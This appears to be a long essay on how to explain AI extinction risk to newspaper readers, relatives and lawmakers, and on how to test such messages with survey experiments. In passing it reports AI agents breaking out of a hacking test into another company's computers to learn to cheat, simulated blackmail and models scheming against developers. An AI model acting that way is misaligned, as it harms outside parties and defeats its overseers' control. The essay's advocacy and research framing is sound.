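This paragraph is invented, but most of its faults come from published pieces:

> Contrary to what Yann LeCun claims, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence mean that a misaligned superintelligence will kill us by default. Imagine asking a genie for a strawberry identical to this one at the cellular level, except that the genie is ten thousand times smarter than you and evolution designed it. Models are already escaping and blackmailing people. Once recursive self-improvement begins, AI will seed every city with dormant viruses, wake them with a chemical signal and hunt down the survivors with drones. Scientists at Anthropic have found a 10% chance of this by 2030. Humanity must wake up before it is too late.

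| Words in the paragraph | What is wrong with them |
|---|---|
| "Contrary to what Yann LeCun claims" | The reader may never have heard of LeCun, and hasn't raised his objection. |
| "orthogonality thesis", "instrumental convergence", "misaligned" | Jargon. The first is the idea that an AI could be highly intelligent and still have almost any goal. |
| The genie and the strawberry | The analogy needs explaining, and evolution makes it worse. |
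| "Models are already escaping and blackmailing people" | The blackmail was in a simulation, and the escapes happened during tests. |
| Viruses, signal and drones | It sounds like a film, and a reader can reject any one of the three. |
| "Scientists at Anthropic have found a 10% chance of this by 2030" | One person's guess about extinction by any means has become a company's finding about one plot. "More than" has gone, and so has more than half of the decade. |
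| "Humanity must wake up" | It asks nobody to do anything definite. |

The paragraph also contradicts itself, because it says that AI "will" kill us and then gives a 10% chance. A rewrite of about the same length as a short letter to a newspaper could go like this:

> Companies are trying to build AI that is far more capable than people, and nobody yet knows how to make sure it would do what we want. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, with their usual safeguards off. About 700 of them helped break out of the test and into another company's computers, mainly to learn how to cheat. Nobody had told them to do this, and people stopped them. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, says the risk from today's AI is low. He worries about future systems that people couldn't stop, and he personally guesses there is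 a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Some experts put the chance below 1%, and nobody can measure it. Lawmakers could require independent inspectors to examine the most powerful AI before companies use it.

Cal Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, could accept this as accurate. The first sentence says only that companies are trying to build such a system, which they say openly, and not that they will succeed. The second includes the hacking test and the missing safeguards, the conditions he complains others leave out. He might still think the worry about future systems is misplaced, but he would be disagreeing with Hubinger's forecast, not with the facts.

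A RAND Corporation scientist who wrote about extinction in Scientific American would be harder to convince. The scientist's team began from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. The rewrite holds up against this objection because its main claim is about control. It includes extinction only as one person's guess, alongside a much lower guess.

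Someone as worried as Nate Soares would probably complain that the writer is using Hubinger's guess to avoid giving their own. If the writer shares the fear, that criticism is fair, and the writer can easily fix the problem by replacing "his personal guess" with "my own guess" and giving their own number.

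## Speaking to family, voters and lawmakers

Unlike a newspaper writer, someone speaking to a relative or a politician knows their audience and can plan for it. A relative already trusts the speaker and will probably be at the same family dinner next year. A politician may have less than an hour, and will have to defend in public any opinion they form in the meeting.

### A letter home

George Rosenfeld works on catastrophic risks at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. In April 2026 he went home for Passover and found it hard to have normal conversations without mentioning how much he thought AI might soon change everyone's lives. So he wrote to his family and friends, and in May his employer published his letter, *A personal letter on transformative AI*.

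Rosenfeld begins by describing his job. He admits that the scenarios he thinks about sound like science fiction, says that most economists and policymakers don't take them seriously yet, and adds that he was sceptical for a long time too. He turns to AI only after this, starting with the chatbot his family knows, and explains how a technology that could do everything people can do would differ from the printing press or the computer.

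He begins his account of recent progress by conceding that, as of March 2026, AI hadn't automated many jobs and he didn't find it very useful in his own work. The concession matters because it matches what his family can see for themselves. He then asks his readers to look at the trend instead, citing METR's time horizons and Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year to $9 billion.

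He then describes three risks, ending with the least familiar: people misusing AI to cause a pandemic, a small group seizing power, and AI systems escaping human control, which he calls the "most sci-fi risk of all". He thinks humanity will more likely than not avoid all three. He then describes possible benefits, such as cures for diseases, and admits that they are in tension with his wish for the world to slow down. At the end he asks readers to learn more, form their own views, and prepare to speak up, perhaps to a political representative.

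As an explanation for strangers, the letter attempts too much. It covers three catastrophes, mass unemployment and an economic revolution, with 31 footnotes, and it names no particular law. But people will read a long letter from someone they love, and they are unusually good at judging whether the writer means it. They can't judge his expertise as easily, and in his forum post introducing the letter, Rosenfeld says he isn't a subject-matter expert and that readers shouldn't treat his specific claims as independent evidence. Figures in a letter like this also go out of date, and by the time Coefficient Giving published it, Anthropic's revenue had reportedly reached $45 billion a year.

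Most of the public responses came from people who already knew the subject. One had recently "ruined Greek Easter" in the same way. Another had seen commenters on a popular video about AI judge the technology by its current or past abilities and miss the trend. A third offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI transforming the world soon. Nobody identified themselves as one of Rosenfeld's relatives, so the responses don't show whether he persuaded the people he wrote to.

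Relatives can return to a conversation about AI, which a stranger giving a talk usually can't. Instead of betting, each person could write down what they expect AI to be doing by the next holiday, and the family could compare notes then.

### Forty-five minutes with a lawmaker

ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, mainly by asking politicians for meetings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, one of its advisers, describes briefings to British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, including members of the House of Commons (MPs), the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

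About 80 to 85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so the office rarely has anyone to study AI. Many of the politicians were grateful for somewhere to ask silly questions.

A briefing takes about 45 minutes and draws on a small stock of material:

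- the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, with the list of people who signed it
- polls, including one in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them
- recent press articles, which politicians often ask to keep
- a comparison with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to demonstrate safety first
- an experiment in which AI models schemed against their developers
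- a request to back ControlAI's campaign publicly

García Martínez puts the signatures first because a politician who sees Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the big AI companies among the names will ask why these people are worried. Without the signatures, the politician would ask an unknown campaigner how AI could cause extinction, and the campaigner would have to prove it from scratch.

Engagious, which tested messages on American voters, found almost the opposite. Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei didn't convince conservatives in its first round. The cases differ, since the 2023 list also includes independent scientists, and politicians are used to judging a proposal by who supports it. Nobody has tried both openings on the same kind of audience. When a politician suspects the executives of hype, García Martínez points to Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees who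 risked losing valuable shares.

The pitch also has to be one that politicians can repeat, because people will ask them why they back the campaign, and "nice people persuaded me" is a poor answer. García Martínez therefore uses the short phrase "AI is grown, not built" to sum up how developers make a model.

Some objections were about AI itself. One staff member thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Other objections were about institutions. One politician assumed that a company's board would stop any dangerous project, and García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. Some people argued that a country unable to remove suicide videos from the internet had no hope of controlling AI. The adviser replies that this is a reason to act before the technology is released.

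### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

One in three of the politicians García Martínez met backed the campaign by signing ControlAI's four-sentence *Campaign Statement*. The first sentence says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The next two contrast useful specialised AI with superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". The last calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

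This is a weaker commitment than a headline about "lawmakers who recognise extinction risk" would suggest. On a strict reading, signatories agree that other people have warned of extinction. The statement includes no call for a ban, no date and no named bill, and signatories don't promise to vote for anything. They do accept that superintelligence would be a security threat, and they risk some ridicule by letting ControlAI publish their names beside that claim.

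Signatories also want different things. Ahmed (2026) interviewed Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* She said success would include both guardrails on superintelligence and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. Another signatory, Hunt, went well beyond the statement in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, arguing for an international pause.

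Alex Sobel, a Labour MP on the list, also went further. In September 2026 he introduced a bill, drawn up by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence, with possible prison sentences. He told the Commons that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister to support the bill. At least four of them were also on ControlAI's list. The government said the bill was the wrong approach, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

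### What the count can show

*The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reported in February that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers and that 112 had backed its campaign. These numbers don't give the success rate of the briefings, because some backers signed by email without having one. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza) found that about 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters when they met ControlAI went on to back the campaign. It also reported that the total number of backers had reached 125 by 5 May, with 93 in the UK Parliament and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

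Even a rate of one in two is hard to interpret on its own, because the politicians who accept a meeting are probably more curious about AI than those who ignore the email. It is also unclear how many would have signed something similar without the meeting, since AI was constantly in the news that year.

lgonza and a co-author tried to supply a comparison by looking at eight other British campaigns. The table shows ControlAI and the three that seem most useful.

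| Campaign | Lawmakers | Time taken | Staff working on lawmakers | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | Private briefings |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | About 12 months | 3 to 5 | Public pressure and local referendums |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | About 5½ years | 1 to 2 | Pressure from constituents |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3½ years | 10 to 20 | Mass letter-writing by 200,000 people |

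ControlAI recruited about 94 lawmakers a year, slightly faster than the People's Pledge and about twice as fast as Zero Hour. It had no contacts in Parliament when it began, and hardly any politician had discussed its subject. This is good evidence that cold emails and frank briefings can win signatures quickly.

The table is weaker evidence that these campaigns change policy. They asked for different things, and MPs risked very little by signing the Big Ask's motion. lgonza chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so the table leaves out any that collected names and then faded. Both writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that ControlAI commented on their draft. They also say that signatures aren't policy. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI's list had by May led to two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed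 amendment on emergency shutdowns of AI systems.

ControlAI could have run a fairer test with little extra effort. It could have put the lawmakers in random order, briefed only the first half for a year, and compared how often each half raised the subject in Parliament, whose official record anyone can search. Because the UK campaign is so far along, this test would now be easier to run in a country where ControlAI is just starting.

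The September letter also asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to use Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. On 30 November he announced that controlling AI would be the main goal of that year. But WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that he cited the judgement of the government's own AI Security Institute. His advisers, the summer's break-ins, the letter or some mixture of these may have persuaded him, and the number of signatures doesn't show how much credit the letter deserves.

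### Speaking to one political side

In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, an American psychology professor, argued against superintelligence at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, which drew about 1,200 people from the nationalist right. He thought most AI safety campaigners leaned left and were neglecting possible allies on the right, at a time when Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress.

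Miller introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent. He covered extinction quickly, because he had found many people strangely unconcerned by it, and spent most of the talk on what superintelligence would do if humanity survived. He argued that it would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He said AI tutors would teach children the values of San Francisco, and permanent unemployment would leave every family dependent on the state. He compared AI systems to immigrants who take jobs and never assimilate, and said their builders were making themselves a new god. He asked for a worldwide halt and for society to shun anyone who tried to build superintelligence.

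He then posted the text online for people who work on AI risk. One reader, who opposed national conservatism, was glad that somebody was warning conservatives but thought it disrespectful and manipulative to talk as if he shared their fear of atheism and genetic engineering. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades and now considered himself agnostic, and that he accepted modest genetic selection but opposed replacing humanity with machines. The reader also thought Miller's argument that nobody should rely on technology companies to keep paying everyone an income would work even better on the left.

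Another reader, who doubted the extinction argument but welcomed the talk, challenged Miller's claim that the more people know about AI, the more likely they think doom is. Miller narrowed the claim to people who know about AI *risk*. The narrower claim is much less impressive, because people who are already worried are the most likely to study the risk.

Choosing arguments that matter to an audience is ordinary courtesy. A secular speaker can tell a church group why AI companions might weaken marriage, and can mention being secular. Miller's talk is harder to defend where it relies on hostility. He wanted AI to be a human issue rather than a partisan one, yet he told his audience that the companies were their political enemies. Listeners persuaded this way may lose interest if the companies ally with their party. People on the other side who hear the recording have a reason to side with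 the companies.

Miller was pleased with the questions he got and with the interest from conservative media, but nobody measured whether the audience changed its mind. His reason for choosing that audience also weakened fourteen months later, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress.

A different approach is to find one text that both political sides will sign. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, points to an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Each can speak to their own side without insulting the other, though a text both accept will leave out the arguments each side finds most moving.

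### When fear of AI follows party lines

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares Americans' answers in 2023 and September 2026.

| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about AI. Three years later there was a 17-point gap, almost entirely because liberals had become more worried. Conservatives' level of worry barely changed, even as AI improved enormously and, in the last summer of that period, broke into another company's computers.

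That has at least two possible explanations. Liberals may have grown more worried because they distrust Trump and the technology executives close to the government. Or events may have alarmed everyone, while conservatives were reassured by Trump, who posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Two polls aren't enough to show which explanation is right. The first would be a poor sign for campaigners, even though it raised the poll numbers, because worry that depends on who is president may fade when someone else takes office.

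The danger is that people start answering questions about AI based on which side they are on, as Dan Kahan suspects they do with climate change. If that happens, a new incident or a better explanation will mostly persuade people who were already sympathetic.

This is a practical problem in the United States, where one party can seldom pass a major law alone. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a president's veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House of Representatives. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats 56 senators and at least 259 representatives in the new Congress. Even if every Democrat voted for an AI law, it would need four Republican senators to pass. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

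The partisan split hasn't yet extended to support for AI laws. According to Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Wiblin says Democrats and Republicans feel roughly the same about AI. This is compatible with YouGov's result because Wiblin is describing views of AI in general, while YouGov asked about the end of humanity. A speaker can therefore ask a conservative audience to support outside testing without first persuading them about extinction risk.

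British experience is also a reason to keep more than one party involved. The Conservative Environment Network spent 15 years building a caucus that peaked at more than 130 Conservative MPs. After the party's defeat in 2024, the caucus had 49.

### A few decision-makers or many voters

Campaigners with limited money have to choose between persuading the people who make the laws and persuading the people who elect them.

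The best argument for starting with lawmakers is that most of them have never heard the case. Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, says policy experts warned the group that politicians couldn't listen to talk of extinction and that it should raise current issues instead. He thinks the experts mistook a lack of information for a problem of persuasion. The signatures support him, at least on whether politicians will listen. Private meetings are also inexpensive and let a politician ask questions. A few hundred people can learn about a danger much faster than a whole country can, which matters if AI is moving quickly.

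ControlAI's results show that meetings produce signatures far more efficiently than emails. By lgonza's estimate, British supporters sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which brought in five to ten backers. That is at least a thousand emails per backer, compared with about two meetings per backer for ControlAI's advisers.

But most of the people ControlAI briefed don't decide policy. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. A government can praise a backbench MP's speech without changing its policy. Voters are harder to ignore, and they can put pressure on ministers without meeting them. The two campaigns in the table that contributed to a law or a referendum, the Big Ask and the People's Pledge, both built wide public pressure as well as recruiting politicians.

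American voters showed some of that power in November 2026. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of power bills or noise, so the result is not a clear mandate on AI. Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash. Because public pressure is imprecise, a legislature could respond by restricting new data centres without regulating the training of dangerous models.

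The two strategies fail in different ways, which is a good reason to combine them. If voters become alarmed but no lawmaker understands the problem, the first popular bill will probably address something else. If lawmakers understand it but voters don't care, their bill will wait behind others. ControlAI does some of both. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) reports more than 160,000 messages from constituents to American and British lawmakers, alongside the organization's briefings.

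A group with three people to spare can sensibly start by meeting politicians, because three people can brief a parliament in a year or two but can't start a mass movement. They should leave each politician with a specific, already drafted measure that could pass as soon as the public starts asking for one.

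## Testing a message before using it

Campaigners can't judge their own letter about AI by rereading it, because they already agree with it. They will learn more by showing it to strangers, provided they can also work out what those strangers would have said without reading it.

The letter about the Hugging Face break-in ended by suggesting that lawmakers require independent inspectors. Suppose a campaign shows it to 500 people, and 55% then agree that Congress should pass such a law this year. The letter may have increased support, made no difference, or even reduced it.

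### A fair comparison

A survey experiment solves this problem by randomly assigning people to read either the letter or something else. In a large sample, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Any difference in their answers is then due to either the letter or chance, and a statistician can calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

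The second group should read a control text of about the same length on an unrelated subject. Both groups then put in the same effort, and the researchers can drop careless readers from each by the same rule. But only the letter's readers will have just been thinking about AI, and that alone might change their answers. Researchers can measure this effect by having a third group read a neutral description of AI.

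Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial at Cornell University that deals with both problems. They planned to show each of 1,500 people one of three videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the control video is about the Coase theorem, an economic idea about bargaining. A random half of the participants would also see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools" before the questions, so the researchers could measure the effect of mentioning AI.

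Bottan and Preuss listed nine main outcomes three days before their trial was due to start, so readers will be able to tell if they report only the results that came out well by chance. Even if they report all nine, some may look significant by chance. If a message has no effect and the nine answers are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance threshold is $1 - 0.95^{9}$, or 37%. Each result therefore needs a stricter threshold, like the one Hoes and Gilardi used. A campaign can avoid this problem by naming one main outcome in advance.

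That outcome should leave room for change. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans already wanted compulsory safety standards for AI companies, so even an excellent letter could hardly raise that figure. Researchers who ask a question before and after the reading also have to keep its wording the same. In the study of human-like language, the wording of the question about losing control of AI changed between the two.

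### How many people to ask

The smaller the groups, the more luck matters. To choose a size, researchers first decide on the smallest improvement they want to be able to detect. They then set the significance level, usually 5%, which is how often a useless message will appear to have an effect. They also set the power, usually 80%, which is how often the test will detect a real improvement of the chosen size. The number of people needed in each group is

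$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share who agree after the control text and $p_2$ the share who agree after the letter. The two $z$ values come from the bell curve, and are 1.96 for a 5% significance level and 0.84 for 80% power. For a rise from 50% to 55%,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.25 + 0.2475)}{0.05^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4975}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}560$$

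The campaign would need about 3,120 people in all. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting an improvement half as large would take roughly four times as many people.

| Agree after the control text | Agree after the letter | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 6,300 |

Choosing between two good drafts is harder than showing that one works. If one draft brings agreement to 55% and the other to 57.5%, the campaign must test each on about 6,200 people to tell them apart reliably.

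Small tests also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 250 people in each group, the observed gap has to be nearly 9 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A letter that really adds 5 points can reach that threshold only if chance inflates its result, and the campaign will then think the letter is nearly twice as effective as it is. Bottan and Preuss planned for 250 people in each of their main groups, but their test is more precise than that number suggests because 500 people watch each video and most of their outcomes combine several answers instead of relying on a single yes or no.

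### A talk about extinction at Harvard

Few tests of messages about AI risk meet these standards. Trippenbach and colleagues ranked their messages without a control group, and Engagious played its two scripts to different people a few weeks apart. A study of an event at Harvard University is worth examining closely because it discloses more of its limits than most.

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who thinks people should talk plainly about extinction, gave a 13-minute talk on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections gathered beforehand from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions afterward. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience just before and just after the event, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). About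 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 of them.

The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and those figures are the midpoints of the 40–60% range and the next one up. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

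| Heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing. The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were two people, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence of a downward trend weak. They suggest that experts were better able to weigh Kestin's objections, such as the idea that models trained on human writing may understand human values. Or experts may already have heard the arguments. The categories are also unreliable because people rated their prior knowledge only after the event, and someone who found the talk startling may have decided they had known very little.

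The people in the room had chosen to attend, and before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate of the risk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The audience's reaction is therefore weak evidence of how people who would never go to such a talk might respond. In addition, 40 of the 129 people who took the first survey did not take the second. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the remaining 89 would look more persuaded than the whole audience was.

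Without a control group, nobody can separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of spending an hour thinking about extinction or answering the same question twice. The audience also answered right after hearing a speaker whose view was obvious, so some may have felt pressure to move towards it, though the survey's anonymity would have reduced that pressure a little. Kestin and Soares did not survey people again later, so we don't know how long the increase lasted.

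An organiser could improve on this at almost no cost by randomly assigning half the audience to answer the survey only before the talk and the other half only afterwards, so that nobody answers twice. With 90 people in each half, the survey could reliably detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who agree with a statement, but not a much smaller one. To learn about people who wouldn't normally come, the organiser would have to pay a broader sample to attend and randomly send some of them to a talk on another subject.

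### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study in which 79% of 100 Americans said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a short text. The whole survey, including the reading, took about three minutes. Wilson concluded that short explanations can definitely change how concerned people are.

Each person read one of four texts. One described experts' worries, and another explained how an AI might take its goals too literally. The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The last was a story about people gradually losing control of AI. Nobody read a control text or gave an opinion beforehand. Wilson asked people afterward whether the reading had affected their concern. They could answer "less", "no change", or one of three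 degrees of "more", so three of the five answers matched the result Wilson hoped for. Twenty of the participants were friends and family.

Asking people how a text changed their concern about AI would be a poor test even with balanced answers. To answer accurately, they have to work out what they think now, imagine what they would think if they hadn't read the text, and compare the two. Graham and Coppock (2020), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that many people appear to report how strongly they hold an opinion instead of how much it changed. They cite a 2017 Alabama poll that asked how allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a candidate for the Senate, affected voters' support for him. 29% said the allegations made them more likely to support him, but they probably meant that they supported him anyway. In the same way, someone who has worried about AI for years may tick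 "much more concerned" after reading a text that told them nothing new.

Graham and Coppock checked people's reports of how information had changed their opinions against randomised experiments on the same information. The self-reports got the direction of the change wrong in 12 of 20 comparisons, according to *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)*, which corrects small mistakes in the published version. The researchers recommend asking people for their opinion now, and then what they would have said without the information. That method got the direction wrong in three of the 20. In an example about a new COVID variant in SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, 39% of people said the variant had made them more concerned when asked directly, but only 17% did with the recommended method. That method still records only what people believe about their own change, so a control group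 is better whenever researchers can decide who sees the message.

The ranking of the four texts is also uncertain, as Wilson acknowledges. The story raised concern by 1.88 and the text about literal goals by 1.24, on a scale from -1 to 3. With only 25 readers per text, the differences could easily be due to chance. A yes-or-no question asked of two groups of 25 would reliably detect only gaps of roughly 35 percentage points or more.

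A much larger test need not be expensive. Wilson paid $125.71 to recruit 80 people through the website Prolific. At that price per person, recruiting the 3,120 people needed to detect a five-point rise would cost about $4,900.

### Articles about AI's benefits and risks

An American survey experiment run in May 2024 and published in 2025 came closer to the standard. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and matched their sample to the census on age, gender, education, race and region. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing more. A second group also read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI could improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. A third group read an article on the dangers of AI in the same areas, such as more surveillance and students who never learn to write.

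The table shows how far each article moved readers' average answers on seven-point scales, compared with the control group.

| Opinion | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | -0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | -0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
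| Scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

The article on risks changed every opinion in the table at least twice as much as the article on benefits did. It also lowered readers' belief that science solves more problems than it creates, by 0.22 points. This is awkward for campaigners because the public trusts university researchers most on AI safety.

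Having no control text caused a problem. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply that rule to the control group, so it kept people who would have skimmed one. It ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the other two groups. Removing skimmers may explain part of that gap, though the researchers may also have assigned more people to the control group.

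Each article combined several arguments, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. The article on risks dealt mainly with near-term harms. Message length may also matter. In an earlier American experiment with one-sentence messages, 58% of people supported developing AI after no message, 59% after a hopeful one and 55% after an alarming one. Reliably detecting a three-point fall like that would take about 4,300 people in each group.

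### Whether the effect lasts

A campaign needs people to stay persuaded until they vote or write to a representative. Almost all the evidence on how long persuasion lasts comes from topics other than AI, so it is only a guide to how long the effects of a warning about AI would last.

The effects of a message vary a great deal in how long they last. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes an experiment in which a news story favouring regulation of hog farms raised support by 24 points compared with a story against it, and the gap was still 25 points three weeks later. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes talking to a chatbot, either about Republicans' views on the environment or about cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans' views made them feel warmer towards Republicans by 0.46 standard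 deviations, but most of that effect had gone a week later.

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which recontacted 2,782 people five to ten months after persuasive text conversations. About 14% of the AI persuaders' original effect remained, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Television advertising in the 2000 American presidential election lost half its effect in about four days. Researchers still found small effects after six weeks, although less than 1% would have remained after four weeks if the effect had kept halving every four days. This suggests that most persuasion fades quickly and a little lasts much longer. About half of the advertising effect that survived to election day came from the final week. If warnings about AI fade in the same way, a campaign should send its letter shortly before the vote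 it wants to influence.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) is a good model for a follow-up survey. The researchers waited at least four weeks and presented the follow-up as an unrelated study, so participants had less reason to repeat their earlier answers just to be consistent. They got 82% of participants to return and checked that the groups had lost similar shares. In a test of AI warnings, that check would show whether the most frightened readers were avoiding the second survey.

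Follow-up surveys need far more people than most campaigns expect. If a five-point gain shrinks by half, detecting the remaining 2.5 points takes about 6,300 people in each group. With 82% of people returning, the campaign has to start with nearly 7,700 per group. If only 14% of the gain remains, detecting those 0.7 points takes about 80,000 people per group. A small follow-up that finds no effect therefore can't show that the effect has gone. In one of the experiments covered by *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, only about half the sample returned, and the researchers could not distinguish the later effect from either zero or the original effect.

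### Whether it survives a reply

People who read a warning about AI will probably hear someone dismiss it later. A campaign can prepare for this by testing four groups, which read the control text, the letter, a critic's reply, or both the letter and the reply. In the experiment with mock articles, the article on benefits raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points and the article on risks lowered it by 0.67. If these effects added up, people who read both would end up 0.43 points lower than the control group. But nobody in the experiment read both articles, and the researchers say few studies have tested opposing arguments about AI against each other.

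General research on public opinion suggests that the effects of separate messages may not simply add together. *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* reports that when people could choose their own information, they kept the opinion they had formed from the first version of an issue they heard and rejected later versions. That would favour whoever reaches an audience first, so a four-group test should also vary the order of the messages.

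A critic may attack the messenger instead of the argument. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026, some people read a warning that ChatGPT might be biased before a short conversation with it. The most effective warning made the chatbot 28% less persuasive. A campaign could test its letter the same way, by first telling some readers that AI safety groups depend on worried donors.

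### Whether anybody acts

Most message tests record opinions because they are cheap to measure. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compares results from 317 studies and finds that the difference between two messages is usually similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. An opinion survey can therefore help a campaign choose between drafts, but it doesn't show how many people will act.

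A message can change people's opinions without always changing what they do. *Persuasion and Messaging Effects on Climate and Political Attitudes*, a set of research notes, describes a very large study of climate messages in which attitudes changed but donations didn't. One message about scientific agreement changed people's beliefs but made them less willing to do something that required a sacrifice. In two recent experiments with 14,779 people, conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by as much as 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated.

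*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, summarises a British trial of messages about AI risk that measured a real action. In March 2026, the research organisation Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Extinction also scored low in the American message test, but job losses did much better there.

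By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That total covers everyone, so it doesn't show how many signed because of what they had read. The index compares the harms with one another, so extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that a message about extinction would persuade 14% of people.

The trial was larger than Social Change Lab had first planned. Its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for studies with eight groups each. That is at most 200 people per group, enough to detect a difference of about 14 points.

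A campaign can test whether a message gets people to act by ending each text with a link to a real petition and comparing how many people in each group sign. If 5% sign after the control text and 7% after the letter, the campaign needs about 2,200 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Signing takes only a few seconds, so a campaign that wants people to phone their representatives should test that request instead, and expect far fewer people to do it.

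## Judging the effect of a public warning

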